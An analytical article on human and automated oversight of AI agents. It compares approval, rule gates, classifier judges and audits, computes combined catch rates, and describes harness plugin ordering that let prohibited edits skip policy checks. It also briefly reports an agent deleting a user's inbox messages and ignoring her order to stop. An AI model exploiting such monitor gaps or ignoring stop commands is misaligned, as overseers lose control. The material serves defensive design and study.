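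The group with rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with the model. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the requests that followed. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Nothing real was at stake, and the three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. It does suggest that a company should not count "ask" as a decision, because someone still has to decide when the request arrives.

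In a third arrangement, a classifier decides what to block, and a person steps in when it blocks repeatedly. Auto mode in Claude Code works this way. Each block comes with an instruction to the agent not to work around it, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. According to Anthropic, if no user is present, the software ends the process.

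At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect twenty false blocks. A handover is therefore a fairly good sign that the agent keeps overreaching or that the judge has misunderstood the task. But the agent can make several attempts before the handover. If the judge has an independent 89% chance of catching each harmful attempt, the chance that one gets through before the third block is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. The true chance is probably lower, because repeated attempts resemble each other and a cooperative agent will not keep trying.

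In the fourth arrangement, the agent acts and people check afterwards. Dayos, a company that automates office work, combines this with two stricter arrangements for its own IT support, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Dayos scored each type of support ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

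| Share of tickets | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | password resets, access requests | the agent; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | the agent proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | releases of new software, security changes | people; the agent does not touch these |

The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence costs but no error rates. It is also doubtful that access requests belong in the first row. An administrator can revoke wrongly granted access in seconds, but cannot retrieve documents that someone has already copied. An action should count as reversible only if the company can undo its consequences as well as the setting.

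### VeriWeave: allow, review or deny

An arrangement that leaves some cases to people needs an exact test for which cases those are. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, present a gate with three possible decisions. For a proposed action x, the gate finds all the rules that match and decides as follows:

- D(x) = deny, if any matching rule denies the action.
- Otherwise D(x) = review, if a matching rule demands review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches.
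- Otherwise D(x) = allow.

The order in which the rules were written makes no difference, and an action that nobody foresaw goes to a person. A rule can also require specific evidence, such as an approved change ticket, and ten weaker documents do not replace it. The gate checks that the evidence is current, comes from a trusted source and does not contradict anything else.

VeriWeave does not always allow a request that has complete evidence. It sends a request to release new software to review even if the request comes with an approved ticket, test results and a plan for undoing the change, because the rule requires a person to take responsibility for the release. A request to send secret data outside the company matches both a review rule and a deny rule, so the gate denies it.

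Mohsenzadegan and colleagues first ran the gate on 60,000 synthetic cases. It gave the correct answer in 98.9% of them and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. They then removed one part at a time:

| Part removed | Cases wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| Evidence check | 28.7% |
| Priority of deny rules | 21.2% |
| Review of unknown actions | 12.8% |
| Mandatory human review | 8.9% |
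| Use of the policy version in force at the time | 6.7% |
| Check for contradictory evidence | 0.1% |

The program that generated the correct answers used the same logic as the gate, so the high score is unsurprising. The table is more useful because it shows that the parts catch different errors.

A second, more independent test used 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law. Two people with relevant expertise judged the cases separately and agreed on every one, with 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. This agreement suggests that most of the cases were clear. VeriWeave again allowed none of the cases it should have stopped, but there were only 70 of these, so a true error rate of 4% would be compatible with this result. However, it sent 30 of the 80 permitted actions to review, so people would have had to look at 50 cases instead of 20.

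Cedar and another policy engine, OPA, needlessly escalated the same number of cases when given equivalent rules. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight language model used as a judge, made four errors in the 150 cases and also allowed nothing it should have stopped. On these cases, it caused far less unnecessary work than the fixed rules. To reduce needless escalations, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues would write more specific rules for low-risk actions, but they would keep the final decision with the gate because its decisions are repeatable. They also treat reviewers' capacity as part of the control, because overloaded teams may bypass the gate.

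### What two imperfect checks achieve together

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. An automatic judge catches 89% of the harmful actions, and a human reviewer catches 13.6%. The judge also wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless actions. All three rates are from Anthropic, but the 0.4% comes from a different test than the other two, so the comparison is illustrative. It also assumes that the reviewer never blocks a harmless action.

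| Arrangement | Requests the reviewer sees | Harmful actions stopped, of 20 | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer decides everything | 10,000 | 2.7 (13.6%) | 0 |
| Judge decides everything | 0 | 17.8 (89.0%) | 40 |
| Reviewer can release what the judge blocked | 58 | 2.4 (12.1%) | 0 |
| Judge's blocks are final; reviewer checks what it passed | 9,942 | 18.1 (90.5%) | 40 |

In the third row, a harmful action stays blocked only if both the judge and the reviewer catch it, so the combined catch rate is 0.89 × 0.136 ≈ 0.121. The company would do slightly worse than with no judge. In the last row, a harmful action gets through only if both miss it, so the combined catch rate is 1 − 0.11 × 0.864 ≈ 0.905. The rate is this high only because the reviewer cannot undo the judge's blocks. A reviewer who could release blocked actions and also checked the others would decide every case,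 and the catch rate would fall to 13.6%.

Both calculations assume that the judge and the reviewer make errors independently. In Anthropic's experiment, the errors overlapped, and testers were much less likely to catch a command that the classifier had missed. With the reported overlap, the reviewer who can release blocked actions would leave 13.0% of harmful actions blocked instead of 12.1%, and the reviewer who checks the actions the judge passed would raise the total blocked to 89.6% instead of 90.5%.

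Overlap between what the judge and the reviewer catch helps when both must catch an action and hurts when either one is enough, because the share that both catch and the share that at least one catches always add up to 0.89 + 0.136 = 1.026. If the reviewer caught only actions that the judge also caught, both would catch 13.6% and at least one would catch 89%. If the reviewer caught everything the judge missed, those shares would be 2.6% and 100%. To check what the judge passed, a company should therefore choose someone who has information the judge lacks, such as which supplier is a relative of the office manager.

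Attention may also change. A reviewer of blocked actions sees 58 requests instead of 10,000, and about 31% of them are harmful instead of 0.2%. Someone who expects to find problems will probably look harder, so the figure of 13.6% may be too low here. The arrangement improves quickly with the reviewer:

| Reviewer's catch rate | Harmful actions stopped, of 20 | Harmful actions released |
|---|---|---|
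| 13.6% | 2.4 | 15.4 |
| 50% | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 90% | 16.0 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 17.8 | 0 |

Even a perfect reviewer cannot stop any harmful action that the judge has not already blocked. The benefit of review is that the 40 harmless actions can go ahead. If the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions, the company releases about 22 harmless actions for each harmful one. That ratio may be acceptable when the harmful action is cancelling a calendar entry, but not when it is paying a fraudster.

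There is little evidence that reducing the number of requests is enough to produce such a reviewer. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. In Yan's experiment, the rules cut the number of requests per person from 18 to an average of 10.9, but these people approved more of the overreach than those who answered all 18.

Having the reviewer check all 9,942 requests the judge passed would take about 28 hours at ten seconds each, and would stop only 0.3 additional harmful actions on average. The company would do better to have the reviewer check only the passed actions that are irreversible.

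The judge's catch rate matters more than any of these refinements. In the independent test with vague requests, auto mode's classifier missed about 70% of the forbidden actions it received. At that rate, the judge alone would stop about 30% of harmful actions, and a reviewer who checked the rest would raise the total only to 39%.

### Why the order matters

These calculations assume that both checks run. In a November 2026 study of five harnesses, *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, Xia, Lu and colleagues show that one check can silently prevent the other from running. A harness is the software around a model that passes on its tool calls and asks for approvals, and companies often extend it with plugins from different developers.

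In one of them, DeepSeek Harness, a policy plugin checks tool calls against a company's rules, and an approval plugin asks the operator. The harness consults the plugins in the order in which they registered, and stops as soon as one gives an answer. Xia and colleagues put the policy plugin first. This is what happened next:

1. The policy plugin ran in a trial mode that only observes, and it evaluated the agent's first edit to a file.
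2. The operator switched it to enforcement, as the documentation describes. To do this, the harness removed the plugin and registered it again, now behind the approval plugin.
3. The agent proposed an edit that the policy prohibits. The approval plugin asked the operator, who approved it.
4. This answer ended the chain. The edit ran, and the policy plugin never evaluated it.

The operator's switch to enforcement had stopped the policy plugin from checking edits, and it evaluated none of the five test edits. When Xia and colleagues disabled the approval plugin and enabled it again, the approval plugin moved to the back of the order, and the policy plugin evaluated all five. The next switch undid this. The harness gave no warning and showed both plugins as active. The policy plugin still blocked a forbidden attempt to read a file, so an engineer who tested only file reads would have concluded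 that the policy was in force.

A saved permission had a similar effect in a second harness, OpenCode, where the policy plugin reviews only requests that still need approval. In four runs, the operator answered one request with "always", and the next prohibited edit ran without a policy check because it no longer needed approval. In two comparison runs, the operator answered "once", and the plugin evaluated every later edit.

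In both harnesses, a person's approval was enough to release a prohibited edit, although nobody had written that into a rule. Xia and colleagues chose their cases to expose such differences, so the study does not show how many companies have the problem.

They also tested other ways to place the policy check:

| Placement | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Policy plugin first, then the harness's own approval question | the policy plugin evaluated every edit, before and after the switch | the operator must approve even edits that the policy allows |
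| Policy check after all the plugins | no prohibited edit ran | no policy record of edits that the operator had already rejected |
| Policy check immediately before the tool runs (OpenCode) | the check covered every edit, despite the saved permission | the check could not ask a person, so it refused cases meant for escalation |

Good results do not show that every check ran. In one task, an agent added a feature to a program, and its work passed all 390 tests with either placement of the approval question. When the question came after the policy plugin, each of the agent's 44 attempts to edit files or run commands received a policy decision, but with the approval plugin, none of its 19 attempts did.

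For the purchasing agent, the safest sequence is to check the prohibitions, ask the manager for approval, and check the prohibitions again just before the order is sent, since the price or the supplier's status may have changed since the first check. After every restart, update or settings change, someone should propose a forbidden test order, have a manager approve it, and confirm that the gate still blocks it.

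### Trade-offs

| | Person approves everything | Rules first, people for the rest | Judge first, people after repeated blocks | Action first, audit later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | many, once requests pile up | few that a deny rule describes; the rest depend on people | those the judge does not recognise | all take effect; the audit finds some |
| False blocks | few | wherever a rule is too broad | few in ordinary work, many with vague requests | none |
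| Delay | for every action | only while a person decides | a second or so per check | none |
| Attention | constant | depends on how much the rules settle | rare | a regular sample |
| Upkeep | little | rules, lists and sources of evidence | prompt, and new tests for each model | samples and procedures for undoing mistakes |
| Auditability | who approved, but not why | rule, version and facts | the verdict may differ on a second run | good if the logs are complete |
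| Exceptions and appeal | easy to grant, also for bad reasons | need a written exception or a reviewer | the user can overrule most blocks | an explanation and a correction afterwards |

In the tests by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, Gemma took an average of 1.34 seconds per decision, compared with 2 milliseconds for OPA and 9 milliseconds for Cedar, although the programs ran on different systems. For 500 actions, Gemma's decisions add about 11 minutes, much less than the wait for a manager who answers the next morning.

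Upkeep is easy to underestimate because a correction can cause new errors. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, attacked auto mode with invented dangerous actions, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest running old cases through each new version of a policy and listing every decision that changes, so that people can inspect newly allowed actions before the version takes effect. They also suggest introducing a gate gradually, by testing it without enforcement and then enforcing only the clear cases at first.

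For audits, VeriWeave stores each decision with its reasons and a fingerprint of the policy version, so an auditor can repeat an old decision under the old rules. It also links the records:

h_i = SHA256(h_{i−1} ∥ R_i)

Here R_i is the new record, h_{i−1} is the fingerprint of the previous entry, and SHA256 is a standard function that produces a completely different fingerprint if even one character in the input changes. If someone alters an old record, all later fingerprints stop matching. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere or sign the records.

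A person who wants to challenge a block needs to know what would change it. VeriWeave can compute this by rerunning the decision with altered facts. An employee might learn that the gate would release an order if it came with a current security review, which the employee can then supply. Or the employee might learn that a deny rule applies, so no document would help and the order can proceed only with a time-limited exception or a change to the rule.

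### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government combines limits on agents, human checkpoints, technical controls and user training in one official guide. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information launched it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The guide is not law. The right-hand column applies it to the purchasing agent.

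| Part | What IMDA recommends | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the agent | only the tools and data it needs; its own identity, linked to a person or department; no more authority than the person it acts for | purchasing tools only; a buyer with a limit of EUR 1,000 cannot give the agent a higher one |
| Human checkpoints | approval before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | orders above EUR 5,000; an order twice the usual size |
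| Technical controls | fixed rules in software, especially for higher risks; tests, gradual introduction and monitoring | a gate in front of the ordering tool; office supplies first |
| User training | the agent's powers and typical failures; practice in the underlying work | buyers still place some orders themselves |

IMDA prefers to use software rather than instructions for human checkpoints as well. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

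If nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA suggests refusing it by default. This is right for a bank transfer, but it would leave the flooded factory without its pump, so the company also needs a deputy on call. Some of the other recommendations rest on weaker evidence. IMDA suggests that approvers of high-risk actions could be required to write a justification, but the trial with painkiller alerts found no clear benefit from demanding a response. It also treats a low rate of overrides as a possible sign of careless approval, but that rate means little without a separate count of harmful requests.

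One of IMDA's case studies shows a good division of labour between human and automatic controls. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources specifies which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses are eligible and how much it may transfer in total. Protected hardware then checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them. The head of human resources makes one considered decision a month instead of approving each payment. As with Dayos, the case study includes no error rates.

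The guide is still developing. In October 2026, IMDA announced a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The same month, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that the government was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents.

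### Who answers for a wrong rule

IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. This does not settle how to divide responsibility when everyone followed a rule that was wrong. Suppose the purchasing gate checks each order separately against a EUR 5,000 threshold. The agent places two EUR 3,000 orders for furniture that nobody needs, and the supplier refuses to take it back.

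The rule's author decided to count orders one at a time. If the policy's owner had asked for a combined total, the author made a mistake. If nobody asked the owner, the author set company policy without authority. When a language model has written the rule, the person who accepted it is responsible in the author's place, because a model cannot justify the choice to a finance director or bear the loss.

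A software provider is responsible for what it promised. The two harnesses in the ordering study differ in whether their plugins worked as documented. According to its documentation, the policy plugin for DeepSeek Harness "intercepts every tool call". This turned out to be false, so a company that relied on it has a fair complaint. The plugin for OpenCode reviewed only requests that needed approval, as its documentation described, so a company that expected it to enforce a prohibition on all edits chose the wrong tool. As Xia and colleagues point out, a combination can fail even when each part works as promised, and then the fault lies with whoever combined them.

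That is usually the deployer, which also chose the limit, could have tested the gate with split orders, and had the power to switch the agent off. These are good reasons to give it the main responsibility. But a small company can't inspect a provider's model or see what happens inside its service. IMDA recommends settling security and performance obligations in the contract, asking for logs and access controls, and giving the agent less to do if the provider won't supply them. A small customer may have little power to negotiate, so giving the agent less to do is often its only realistic option.

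Approvers should be held responsible only for decisions they could have made differently. The manager here received no request and so bears no blame. Had the manager approved a single order of EUR 6,000, their responsibility would depend on whether the request showed that the furniture was unnecessary and whether there was time to check. If approvers were held responsible regardless, the company could adopt a bad rule, add an approval button, and shift responsibility for the rule to the approver.

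Governments are still working on these questions. In November 2026, Senior Minister of State Jasmin Lau told Singapore's Parliament that the country was developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and international partners (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026). Meanwhile, a company can record who wrote each version of a rule, who accepted it and which cases they tested. A supplier or customer harmed by a wrong rule should not have to work out which of these people made the mistake. The deploying company should accept the complaint and remedy the harm, then recover the cost from its provider if the contract allows it.
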